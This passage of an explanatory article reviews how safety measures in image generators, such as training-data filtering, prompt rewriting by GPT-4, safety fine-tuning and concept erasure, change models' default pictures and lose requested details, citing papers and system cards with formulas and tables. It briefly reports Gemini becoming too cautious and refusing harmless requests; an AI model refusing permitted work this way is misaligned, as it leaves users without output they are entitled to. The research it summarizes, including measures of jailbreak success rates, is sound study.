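| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of one million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Harmless prompts produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, whatever the training data. Filtering couldn't bring the overall figure to zero, partly because the text encoder had learned about unsafe subjects from other data. With the filtered data, replacing that encoder with SafeCLIP, which other researchers had trained to suppress such content, reduced unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%.

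Friedrich and colleagues conclude that filtering does not measurably reduce quality. For the four models in the table, FID stayed between 27.7 and 28.1 and CLIPScore between 0.260 and 0.261. A third score, which predicts human preferences, also hardly changed. But none of these measures can detect a change in defaults, and the researchers did not count attributes across repeated pictures from the same prompt. Their closest measure of variety was another distance between sets of pictures, based on features from a vision model called DINO. This distance roughly doubled for a model trained on only 100,000 pictures, which they interpreted as a loss of variety. It was slightly lower with the filtered data than with the original data (33.1 against 36.4), which does not suggest that filtering reduced variety. However, the pictures used for these figures came mostly from the unsafe prompts.

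The experiment is also a weak test of filtering. Removing 1.2% of a dataset cannot change the overall share of anything in it by more than 1.2 percentage points. A large effect on defaults would have to come from categories that lost a disproportionate number of pictures, as pictures of women may have in OpenAI's data. There is no obvious reason why a filter for nudity and violence would remove pictures of glass tables more often than pictures of wooden ones. The training pictures also all came from other image models, so they already reflected those models' defaults and any filtering behind them.

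The average share of unsafe pictures varied considerably, from 14.5% to 19.3%, across five models trained on the same filtered data with only the random seed changed. Across all the repeats, models trained on the filtered data still produced fewer unsafe pictures than models trained on the original data, at 17.7% against 21.8%. But a default could vary between runs in the same way, so it is risky to draw conclusions from OpenAI's single pair of GLIDE models.

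Later training can also undo much of the benefit of a filter. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on filtered data on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which their classifiers flagged as unsafe. The unsafe share of its output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because it had become better at drawing realistic pictures in general. The researchers have released all their models for research use, so others could give them prompts such as "a ceo" and "a table" and count the results.

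### Letting a language model fill in the details

For its next image model, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexual images and hate symbols. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists more training data and less bias against drawing women as benefits of the change, but gives no before-and-after figures. The model still tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, and to take a Western point of view.

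OpenAI dealt with much of this by rewriting prompts. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 expanded a vague request into a detailed description before passing it to DALL·E 3. OpenAI changed GPT-4's instructions so that it would describe a wider range of people when the user hadn't specified any. For "a portrait of a veterinarian", GPT-4 now added details such as ethnicity that DALL·E 3 would otherwise have filled in. This can make the pictures more varied, but only if GPT-4 varies the details it adds. Any detail it adds every time, such as a golden retriever beside the veterinarian, becomes a new default.

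The new instructions had a modest effect, raising the score on OpenAI's internal test of how well the rewritten prompts matched its guidelines from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched the simpler version for speed and other practical reasons. The scores are useful only for comparing the systems and don't measure what share of pictures had a suitable mix of people.

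Rewriting also introduced mistakes. It added two human onlookers, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles, to one user's prompt about tiny potato kings. Added details could also affect more of the picture than intended. Adding only the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man. In another test, describing a guitarist as Asian made the violinist beside him more likely to look Asian, but describing him as African had no such effect on her.

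Other rewrites removed requested details on purpose. To avoid pictures of real people, ChatGPT changed "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", and LeBron James became "a professional basketball player". ChatGPT also described branded objects in generic terms. Here a safety measure directly replaces a requested detail with default content, because the rewritten prompt leaves the leader's appearance to the image model. OpenAI doesn't report whether those leaders all looked alike. A compliance test would also give different results depending on which prompt it used, since a picture could match the rewritten prompt perfectly without showing the person the user asked for.

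A model's default image for a category can be a famous person. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew real celebrities when the prompt asked only for "a famous pop-star". Making the prompt more general was not enough to prevent this, so OpenAI also added a check on the finished picture.

### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew people of several ethnicities in German uniforms when users asked for a German soldier from 1943, and it drew the American founding fathers as a racially mixed group. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

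The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention ethnicity, but the date and the army imply it. Gemini's tuning overrode this context and produced more ethnic variety than the prompt called for. The soldiers in the pictures were neither common in historical photographs nor typical of that army. A test that checked only for a soldier and a German uniform would have marked the pictures as correct.

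Gemini's mistake shows that safety measures don't always pull images toward a prototype. Tuning can move a default in whatever direction its designers choose, and can apply the new default where it doesn't belong. Raghavan did not explain the mechanism in detail, so the mistake could have come from rewritten prompts, further training or both.

OpenAI later tested for the same kind of mistake, comparing DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o's built-in image generator in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). It used some prompts that leave open what the people should look like, such as "a doctor", and others whose subjects determine it, such as "the founding fathers".

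| What OpenAI measured | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men in pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| People classified as white in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| Open prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Open prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Pictures with the expected people when the subject settled it | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o gave more varied answers to open prompts and also made fewer historical mistakes, so developers may not have to sacrifice accuracy for variety. The comparison can't show which change was responsible, because GPT-4o builds images piece by piece instead of removing noise and was also trained differently. OpenAI said it planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would move the correction from the prompt into the model's weights.

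The 86% figure for men seems to contradict OpenAI's earlier finding that DALL·E 3 tended to draw women. The earlier finding was based on pictures requested by early users, many of whom may have asked for women. The later test used prompts that didn't specify a gender, so it is the better measure of a default. Both results may also reflect the version of prompt rewriting in use at the time.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

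The newer safety documents contain less information about defaults. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describe checks that block unsafe requests and pictures. The September document also mentions filtering the training data. Neither document reports the mix of people the models draw by default, how varied their pictures are, or the results of a test like the one with the founding fathers.

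Google's documents are similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for what is better known as Nano Banana 2, lists dataset filtering, fine-tuning and training on feedback among its safety measures. It also recommends the model for "historically accurate scenes", two years after Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of soldiers, but gives no results for such prompts. Google DeepMind says on its product page that it evaluates "representation", but gives no figures. Google has since introduced Nano Banana 2.1, which Gangwar (2026) reported on in November in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, and Nano Banana 3, which Alessio and Segaran (2026) announced in December in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*.

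One of OpenAI's newer measures resembles prompt rewriting. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that reasons about a request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. OpenAI does not say what the model drew instead. The test also didn't measure whether the model tones down harmless requests that sound risky, because every prompt was an attempt to break the rules.

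GPT Image 2 had the most stereotyped defaults of the models Dai and colleagues tested. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, GPT Image 2 is the developer name for Images 2.0, and OpenAI has not said whether it is a diffusion model. Without access to a version that lacks the safety measures, outside researchers can't tell whether those measures made the stereotypes stronger or weaker.

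## What does safety fine-tuning do to harmless prompts?

Safety fine-tuning changes the weights of a finished model, so it can affect what the model draws for harmless prompts. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. Its method, DRaFT, scores a model's picture with a second program and adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. The paper applied DRaFT to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a classifier for unsafe images as the scorer. For the prompt "swimsuit", the model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits before tuning, and swimsuits laid flat with nobody in them afterwards.

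The tuned model leaves out the person by default. The prompt doesn't mention a person, so the new pictures are as correct as the old ones and would pass a test of prompt compliance. The classifier presumably gave worse scores to pictures with a lot of bare skin, and leaving out the person was an easy way to avoid this penalty. Something similar happened when Clark and colleagues used an object detector to penalise pictures of a farmers' market that included people. Most of the original pictures had people in the background, but the tuned model drew only vegetables.

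The swimsuit example doesn't show that safety tuning pulls a model toward a prototype, because people may find a worn swimsuit just as typical as the flat-laid ones common in shop catalogues. Clark and colleagues give no counts, so it is unclear whether the new pictures were more alike than the old ones. The same method eventually produced very similar pictures when the score measured attractiveness, so it is worth checking whether safety scores have the same effect.

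### Moving unsafe prompts and holding harmless ones in place

DRaFT changed the denoising network, but many later methods change only the text encoder. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung) suggests one reason: many layers of the denoising network contribute to any one concept, so it is hard to remove one there without affecting others.

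A text embedding is a list of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow. Researchers often compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most of these fine-tuning methods turn the embeddings of unsafe prompts in a harmless direction while trying to leave other embeddings unchanged.

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SafeCLIP, a model fine-tuned on pairs of safe and unsafe captions. The researchers took ordinary captions from COCO and had a language model write an unsafe version of each. They then added matching pictures to make 165,000 sets of two captions and two pictures. One part of the loss (the quantity minimized in training) pulls the embedding of each unsafe caption toward the original embedding of its safe partner. Another part holds the safe caption near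 its own original embedding. Further terms do the same for the pictures and keep captions and pictures matched.

The results depend on the quality of the pairs. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unsafe caption about a gun on a table next to a child, which was paired with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. Training on that pair teaches the encoder to treat a scene with a child and a gun as a scene with a cake and fruit. The paper also reports that SafeCLIP reduced CLIP's accuracy at recognising what is in a picture by 22%. SafeR-CLIP instead pairs each unsafe caption with the most similar safe caption in the dataset, which in this case is about a child sitting at a table with some food.

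Ahn and Jung do the opposite in their method, DES (Distorting Embedding Space). For each unsafe prompt, they search for the safe prompt that is least similar to it, because they expect a larger move to be harder for an attacker to undo. Even these safe prompts had some similarity to the word "nudity", so they subtract that direction:

target = s − α × n/‖n‖

Here s is the embedding of the chosen safe prompt, n is the embedding of "nudity", ‖n‖ is its length, and α sets how much to subtract. Training moves the embedding of the unsafe prompt toward this target and the embedding of "nudity" toward that of an empty prompt, while keeping each safe prompt near its original embedding. The process uses 6,911 pairs of prompts and takes about 90 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

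Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, protect harmless prompts less directly. Their method, AdvUnlearn, repeatedly searches for a disguised prompt that still makes the model draw nudity. It then adjusts the text encoder so that this prompt leads the denoising network to a different noise prediction:

target prediction = ε(∅) − η × [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

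In this formula, ε(c) is the original model's prediction for the unwanted concept, ε(∅) is its prediction for the null prompt, and η sets how far to push the new prediction away from the concept. With η = 0, the model would treat the disguised prompt as if it were empty. Zhang and colleagues use η = 1, which pushes the prediction past ε(∅), further from nudity. For harmless prompts, the network's predictions have to stay close to what they were, but the embeddings can change.

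This protection greatly limits the rise in FID. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the text encoder with a simpler method that had no harmless prompts to preserve, FID rose from 16.70 to 59.10. With AdvUnlearn, it rose only to 19.34. However, AdvUnlearn uses only 243 harmless prompts, all of the form "a photo of" followed by a type of object. None specifies a number, colour or position, so the training includes no direct test of whether the model can still distinguish two dogs from three.

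### Why the cost could be close to zero

There is a good argument that changing only the text encoder should do very little harm, because the denoising network stays the same. If the embeddings of a harmless prompt and the null prompt also stay the same, the model will produce an identical picture from the same starting noise. Outputs for harmless prompts can therefore get worse only to the extent that these embeddings change, and most of these methods directly penalise such changes.

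In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) turned the embeddings of 30,000 unsafe prompts toward a right angle with their original directions, without choosing a safe target for them, and kept the embeddings of 30,000 safe prompts as close as possible to where they started. They then gave the original and tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 the same harmless prompts and the same noise, and compared the pictures using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference on which identical pictures score 0. SafeText averaged about 0.21 on each of three sets of 1,000 prompts, while six other methods averaged between 0.50 and 0.67.

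This is a demanding test, and it covers the details the model fills in by default as well as those the prompt requests. If the tuned model draws nearly the same wooden table in nearly the same room, its defaults can't have changed much. The main weakness is that an average difference of 0.21 could include small changes that matter, such as one of three apples disappearing.

DES also did well on the usual measures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Ahn and Jung report that it improved FID from 16.57 to 15.44 and lowered CLIPScore only from 26.46 to 25.52. The average success rate of attempts to get sexual images fell from 78% to about 0.5%. They also show one example where AdvUnlearn leaves out a requested bathroom and another where a different method leaves out a black and white checkered floor, while DES includes both. But FID and CLIPScore, their main measures of image quality, can't show how often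 DES itself leaves something out.

### Checking the details one at a time

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (July 2026), Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues tested these methods with TIFA, which uses separate questions to check the details in each picture. The team included most of the researchers behind SafeR-CLIP. They generated one picture for each of TIFA's 4,081 prompts and had a vision-language model answer 25,829 questions about the pictures. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a guidance scale of 7.5 for every method. The last column of this table shows the average success rate of attempts to get sexual images, across five sets of prompts.

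| Model | TIFA (higher is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Unsafe attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1% |
| SafeCLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES has a better FID than the base model, but its accuracy on TIFA's questions is 4.7 percentage points lower. TIFA has about 6.3 questions per prompt, so DES makes roughly three more mistakes than the base model for every ten pictures, and AdvUnlearn makes about eight more. The base model already gets nearly a quarter of the questions wrong.

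Other tests gave similar results. On the parts of GenEval that Yousaf and colleagues used, the base model scored 60.8, DES 56.7 and AdvUnlearn 54.2. They also tested 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge. The base model scored 56.1, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES scored about a fifth lower than the base model on long prompts, compared with 6% lower on TIFA. The damage may be greater when a prompt contains many details, although the two scales aren't equivalent and 100 prompts is a small sample.

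The figures for SafeCLIP are less certain. Ahn and Jung measured an FID of 17.49 and a CLIPScore of 25.73 for it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, much better than the 33.40 and 22.3 in the table. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 are similar, and the two teams' CLIPScores for DES are almost identical, so the gap probably comes from how each team set up SafeCLIP. Its TIFA score might also have been much higher with Ahn and Jung's setup.

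Yousaf and colleagues argue that FID and CLIPScore create an "illusion" of unharmed quality. This is clearly true of FID, which improved while DES was losing details. CLIPScore did better than they suggest. They compared ten models, including their own method and several that act on the denoising network, and CLIPScore ranks all ten in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie. In this comparison, a seemingly negligible one-point drop in CLIPScore went with a loss of several points on TIFA. CLIPScore was much less useful for identifying which kinds of detail were lost, because it hardly varied between types of content that DES had damaged to very different degrees.

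The comparison did not include SafeText. SafeText's images stayed closer to the originals than AdvUnlearn's did, so it may also have kept more of the requested details, but LPIPS can't show whether it did.

### Harmless prompts move closer together

To explain the losses, Yousaf and colleagues looked at how tuning had rearranged the embeddings of harmless prompts. They first measured embedding spread, the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean:

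S = (1/B) × Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

B is the number of prompts, zᵢ is the embedding of prompt i scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the mean of the zᵢ. The spread ratio is S after tuning divided by S before tuning. A ratio below 1 means the prompt embeddings have moved closer together on average.

For example, suppose there are only two prompts, and their arrows have length 1 and are 60° apart. The tips are then 1 apart, and each is 0.5 from the midpoint between them, so the spread is 0.5² = 0.25. If tuning gives a spread ratio of 0.80, the new spread is 0.20, and each tip is √0.20, or about 0.447, from the midpoint. The angle between the arrows is now about 53°.

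Holding each prompt near its old position gives little protection against this change, because each arrow has to turn only about 3.4° to narrow the gap from 60° to 53°. Its cosine similarity to its original position is still 0.998, so a loss based on cosine similarity barely increases. Prompts that begin close together are even less protected. If "two dogs" and "three dogs" start 10° apart, each arrow has to turn only about half a degree for the same 20% drop in spread, yet the denoising network relies on the small angle between them to draw the right number of dogs.

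Spread doesn't record which prompts are near which. A uniform contraction would leave every prompt with the same neighbours, while a reshuffle could change all the neighbours without changing the spread. Yousaf and colleagues therefore also listed each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after tuning and calculated the overlap:

J = (number of neighbours on both lists) / (number of neighbours on either list)

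If each list has five neighbours and a prompt keeps three of them, the two lists share three neighbours and contain seven distinct ones in total, so J = 3/7, or 0.43. A prompt that keeps four scores 4/6, or 0.67. Ideally, "three golden retrievers" would stay close to "three dogs" and "two golden retrievers", and a prompt about a cat would not come between it and either of them.

DES had a spread ratio of 0.80 and an average overlap of 0.52, so harmless prompts kept roughly two thirds of their neighbours. AdvUnlearn had a spread ratio of 0.72 and an overlap of 0.50. In a separate check on 400 harmless prompts, Yousaf and colleagues ranked all the pairs by distance before and after DES. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.34, so DES rearranged the prompts as well as drawing them together.

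Methods with less spread tended to have lower TIFA scores. Yousaf and colleagues found the same pattern within DES when they divided its results into eleven types of content, with food losing the most. A type's loss on TIFA had a correlation of −0.86 with its spread ratio and −0.90 with its neighbour overlap.

Eleven data points from one method are weak evidence of a cause. If DES disturbed some types of prompt more than others, those types would probably lose spread, neighbours and details together, even if the loss of spread did no harm in itself. Overlap also can't explain why AdvUnlearn lost nearly three times as many points on TIFA as DES, since their overlap scores are almost the same (0.50 for AdvUnlearn and 0.52 for DES).

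### What happens when the distances are put back

Yousaf and colleagues then tried to prevent the rearrangement. Their method, SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization), keeps the safety training of DES and adds two terms to the loss. The spread term is max(0, S before − S after), so it penalises a loss of spread and ignores increases. The neighbourhood term takes each prompt's 15 nearest neighbours in the original encoder and rewards the tuned encoder for preserving the pattern of similarities among them, so a neighbour that was much closer than another should remain so.

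A plain version of the neighbourhood term made the model less safe, perhaps because some of the original pattern was related to nudity. To counter this, SAGE adds the "nudity" embedding to each tuned embedding before comparing similarities. In a smaller test, this reduced the average success rate of unsafe attempts from 4.3% to 1.1%.

Yousaf and colleagues tested the two terms separately and together:

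| Version | TIFA | CLIPScore | Unsafe attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES alone | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| DES with the spread term | 74.5 | 26.2 | 1.1% |
| DES with the neighbourhood term | 76.0 | 26.2 | 1.7% |
| DES with both terms (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

SAGE recovers 3.8 of the 4.7 points that DES loses, with almost no loss of safety. Its spread ratio is 0.96 and its overlap is 0.63. On the long prompts, it scores 53.0, compared with 44.5 for DES and 56.1 for the base model.

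This is stronger evidence than the correlations between damaged embeddings and missing details, which a third factor could explain. Here the researchers kept the base model, the training prompts and the safety loss the same but changed how the training treated distances between harmless prompts, and most of the missing details came back. This also shows that DES didn't have to lose those details to make the model safe.

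The experiment is less clear about which distances matter. The neighbourhood term alone scored only 0.6 points higher on TIFA than both terms together, and Yousaf and colleagues used a single random seed and give no margins of error, so the difference may be chance. They also don't report the spread ratio for the neighbourhood-only version. Preserving the neighbourhoods may also have preserved the spread, in which case the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

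The new terms may instead work because they keep the encoder closer to the original in general. Yousaf and colleagues don't report a comparison that would test this, such as giving more weight to the existing loss that holds each harmless prompt in place. If that restored the details just as well at the same level of safety, the distances between prompts would not be needed to explain the improvement.

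### What replaced the missing details?

Yousaf and colleagues report only the share of TIFA questions answered correctly, so we can't tell from their scores what replaced the missing details. The model may have fallen back on a default, such as the beak colour it would have drawn if the prompt hadn't asked for yellow. It may also have drawn details that belong to another object, or nothing recognisable.

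Some of the data needed to test whether safety tuning strengthens a model's defaults may already exist. About a third of TIFA's questions are multiple choice, so a wrong answer can indicate what the picture showed instead. Researchers could compare the tuned model's wrong answers with what the base model draws when the prompt leaves the detail out. If the tuned model's failures showed the default more often than the base model's pictures did, tuning would probably have strengthened the default.

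The embedding results don't show whether tuning changes default variety either, because spread measures the distance between different prompts, not the range of pictures from one prompt. If tuning moves "two dogs" and "three dogs" closer together, the pictures from the two prompts will probably become more alike. But a hundred pictures from "three dogs" could still show as many breeds and backgrounds as before. They could even become more varied if the embedding now controls the picture less tightly. That would fit Rassin and colleagues' finding that models that more often failed to draw the requested object produced more varied pictures. Yousaf and colleagues' TIFA test can't detect a change in either direction because it uses only one picture per prompt.

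### Broader tuning and newer models

In the TIFA comparison, DES, AdvUnlearn and SAGE targeted only sexual content, while the training data for SafeCLIP and SafeR-CLIP covered twenty kinds of unsafe content, including violence and drug use. Yousaf and colleagues also trained SAGE on prompts about violence and illegal activity, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its CLIPScore was 24.9, compared with 26.5 for the base model and 26.3 for SAGE trained on sexual content alone. They don't report TIFA for this version, but CLIPScore and TIFA ranked the methods very similarly in the main comparison, so SAGE probably loses more details when it covers more kinds of unsafe content.

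SAGE was also less successful on Stable Diffusion 2.1. It scored 75.7 on TIFA, compared with 79.1 for the base model, and 12.2% of unsafe attempts still succeeded. Yousaf and colleagues didn't test DES on that model, so it is unclear how much of the damage SAGE prevented. AlignGuard, a rival method, scored 75.9 but let 36.5% of unsafe attempts succeed.

For more recent models, the evidence comes mainly from broader measures of quality. Hu and colleagues applied SafeText to SDXL and found an average LPIPS difference of about 0.3 on harmless prompts, somewhat more than the 0.21 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ahn and Jung applied DES to FLUX.1 and reduced the average success rate of unsafe attempts from 56% to 9%. They describe the tuned model's FID and CLIPScore as comparable to the original's. However, they said the same of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and DES later turned out to lose details on the closely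 related version 1.4. FLUX.1 has more than one text encoder, and Ahn and Jung tuned each separately. The loss of detail could be smaller than in Stable Diffusion if one encoder preserves a detail that another blurs, or larger if tuning damages the same details in all of them.

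## What happens around a concept that has been erased?

When a prompt names an erased concept, such as nudity, a garbage truck or the style of Van Gogh, the model still has to draw something. Erasure can also affect concepts that nobody wanted to remove. If erasing "cat" makes a model worse at drawing tigers, the model could draw a more common animal instead, which would be a pull toward a default, or it could leave the tiger out.

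### Training a model away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which reverses ordinary guidance so that it pushes away from the concept. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the base model and trains a second copy until its prediction for the concept matches the target that AdvUnlearn later used for its text encoder:

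target prediction = ε(∅) − η × [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

As before, ε(c) and ε(∅) are the original model's predictions for the concept and the null prompt. If one number in the prediction is 5 for "cat" and 2 for the null prompt, the target with η = 1 is 2 − (5 − 2) = −1. ESD takes only 1,000 training steps and needs no data beyond the concept's name, because the model generates its own half-finished pictures to train on.

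The target comes from a formula for how likely each picture x should be after erasure:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Suppose two pictures were equally likely before "cat" was erased, and the original model gives one a 90% probability of showing a cat and the other 10%. With η = 1, the second picture should become nine times as likely as the first. The formula doesn't specify a replacement concept, and it favours pictures that look nothing like the erased concept over close substitutes. This fits a criticism in *All but One* (2023) that ESD tends to turn erased concepts into completely unrelated ones.

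ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the image, and ESD-u changes all the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles lost some of their features too, while ESD-x had little effect on images from prompts that didn't name Van Gogh. They still recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, despite its wider side effects, because models also generate nudity from prompts that don't mention it.

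### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, edits two sets of weights in each cross-attention layer. One set turns a word's text embedding into a "key", which helps determine where in the picture the word has an effect, and the other turns it into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there. If W stands for either set, UCE chooses the new W that makes this sum as small as possible:

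Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² (over erased words) + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖² (over protected words)

In the first part, c is the embedding of an erased word and c* is the embedding of its replacement concept, so the erased word now produces what the replacement used to produce. For an artist, the replacement can be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The second part keeps the output for each protected word p unchanged. The best W has an exact formula, which is why researchers call this closed-form editing.

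Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that other embeddings can still make the model draw nudity after such an edit. In each of three rounds, their method, RECE, calculates one of these embeddings and erases it with the same formula. Their version of the formula multiplies the protected part by 0.1 and adds a regulariser, 0.1 × ‖W − W_old‖², which penalises any change to the weights.

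*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with the surrounding words instead. The text encoder mixes information between words, so in a prompt about an airplane, the other words also carry information about the airplane. MACE first edits the weights so that these words produce the output they would if "sky" replaced "airplane" in the prompt, while leaving the output for "airplane" unchanged. It then trains a small set of extra weights to suppress attention to "airplane" in the part of the picture where the airplane would be. This training concentrates on later denoising steps. When the prompt names a person, the early steps form only a vague face that could belong to anyone, so changing those steps to erase Bill Clinton could also affect images of other people named Bill.

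Lu and colleagues also say that a prompt with an erased concept should produce a natural-looking picture of something generic, such as sky, or of the broader category the concept belongs to. When a prompt uses the erased word itself, default content is therefore a goal of MACE rather than a side effect.

### Why erasing one word moves its neighbours

The formula for closed-form editing makes it possible to work out how far an edit spreads. Suppose the only erased word is "cat", there are no protected words, and the regulariser has a weight of 0.1. Suppose also that the embeddings of "cat" and "tiger" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, a figure invented for this example. The change to the weights is then:

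W − W_old = d cᵀ / (1 + 0.1), where d = W_old c* − W_old c

The displacement d is the move that would take the output for "cat" exactly to the output for the replacement. Each word's output moves by d times the word's similarity to "cat", divided by 1.1. "Cat" has a similarity of 1 to itself, so it moves 1/1.1, or 91% of the displacement. "Tiger" has a similarity of 0.6, so it moves 0.6/1.1, or about 55%, even though the edit didn't target it. A word with a similarity of 0 doesn't move at all.

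Adding "tiger" to the protected list limits the damage. With RECE's weight of 0.1 for protected words, "tiger" moves about 33% of the displacement. With a weight of 1, as in UCE's formula, it moves only 7%, while "cat" still moves 87%. Protection is less effective for a closer neighbour and weakens the erasure more. If the similarity is 0.9 and the weight is 1, the neighbour still moves 22.5% and the erased word moves only 72.5%, because the edit can't move one far without moving the other. The list does little for an unlisted word unless it is very similar to a listed one.

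These percentages describe the output of one layer. How much less a tiger will look like a tiger also depends on the rest of the network. But the calculation explains spillover in UCE and RECE without relying on a contraction of the text embeddings like the one Yousaf and colleagues measured, since neither method changes the text encoder.

It also suggests why UCE looked nearly harmless in an early test. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, with no protected list, and checked the other nine with an image classifier. On average, the classifier recognised those nine 78.2% of the time before erasure, 79.8% after UCE and 63.2% after ESD-u. The ten objects included a golf ball, a church and a parachute, which are so different that spillover between them should be small.

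Erasing many concepts at once does more harm than erasing a few. Gandikota and colleagues erased varying numbers of artists from a list of 1,000, up to the whole list, while protecting the rest, and generated pictures from ordinary COCO captions. Erasing 100 artists lowered the CLIP score only from 31.3 to 30.1, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1 and badly degraded the pictures. Erasing 50 barely changed the score, yet the same prompt and starting noise gave a visibly different picture than before (an LPIPS difference of 0.22). Some of the changes were probably in details that the captions left open, but nobody measured whether those details had become more uniform.

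### The choice of replacement concept

When Gong and colleagues gave the prompt "nudity" to a model edited with UCE, it produced only landscapes and other unrelated pictures, because the word now had the same effect as an empty prompt. That may be acceptable for the erased word, but the edit also shifts neighbouring words, and what replaces the erased word determines how they shift.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how erasing one concept affects others, using 25 concepts in five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of every concept and counted how often it was among an image classifier's top five guesses. When they erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, by replacing it with the empty prompt, the model stopped producing recognisable springers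 altogether. It also became much worse at the four other dog breeds, while most of the unrelated concepts hardly changed.

They then repeated the erasures with seven different replacements for the same concept:

- A synonym caused the least damage to other concepts but didn't remove the erased one effectively.
- A close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, preserved other concepts best among the replacements that did remove it.
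- Two unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt.

The other options were a second close relative and the name of the broader category, such as "dog". The worked example gives one reason for the pattern. "Tiger" moves 55% of the displacement whatever the replacement is, but the displacement is shorter when the replacement is close to "cat". Bui and colleagues trained their models instead of using the closed formula, but they similarly explain that turning a springer into another dog requires a less drastic change to the weights.

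Replacing an erased concept with its broader category is the obvious way to get a bland, prototypical substitute, but replacing it with a specific relative preserved other concepts better. A user who asks for a springer spaniel then gets a Clumber spaniel, which is no more of a default dog than the springer. Bui and colleagues' method, AGE, searches automatically for the replacement, which can be a mixture of several concepts.

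*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports less success with related replacements. The researchers replaced Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", but neighbouring concepts still often came out badly. This doesn't contradict the result for spaniels, since the researchers tried only two replacements and both were broad categories.

### Concepts that the model already drew badly

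In Bui and colleagues' test, nearly every erasure made the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds bells on a church roof) harder to recognise, even when the erased concept was as unrelated as Taylor Swift or guns. The classifier had recognised these two in only about 60% of the base model's pictures, compared with nearly 100% for the other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector, which that version also drew poorly before any erasure.

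Part of this fragility may come from the scoring. A clear picture of a saxophone can get somewhat worse and still stay in the classifier's top five, but similar damage could push a barely recognisable oboe out. The result is the same for someone who wants an oboe, but the score doesn't show that erasure disturbs rare concepts more deeply inside the model, and a concept that a model draws badly isn't necessarily atypical. A saxophone that is still recognisable may also have lost details that the score doesn't measure.

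### How much damage do neighbours suffer?

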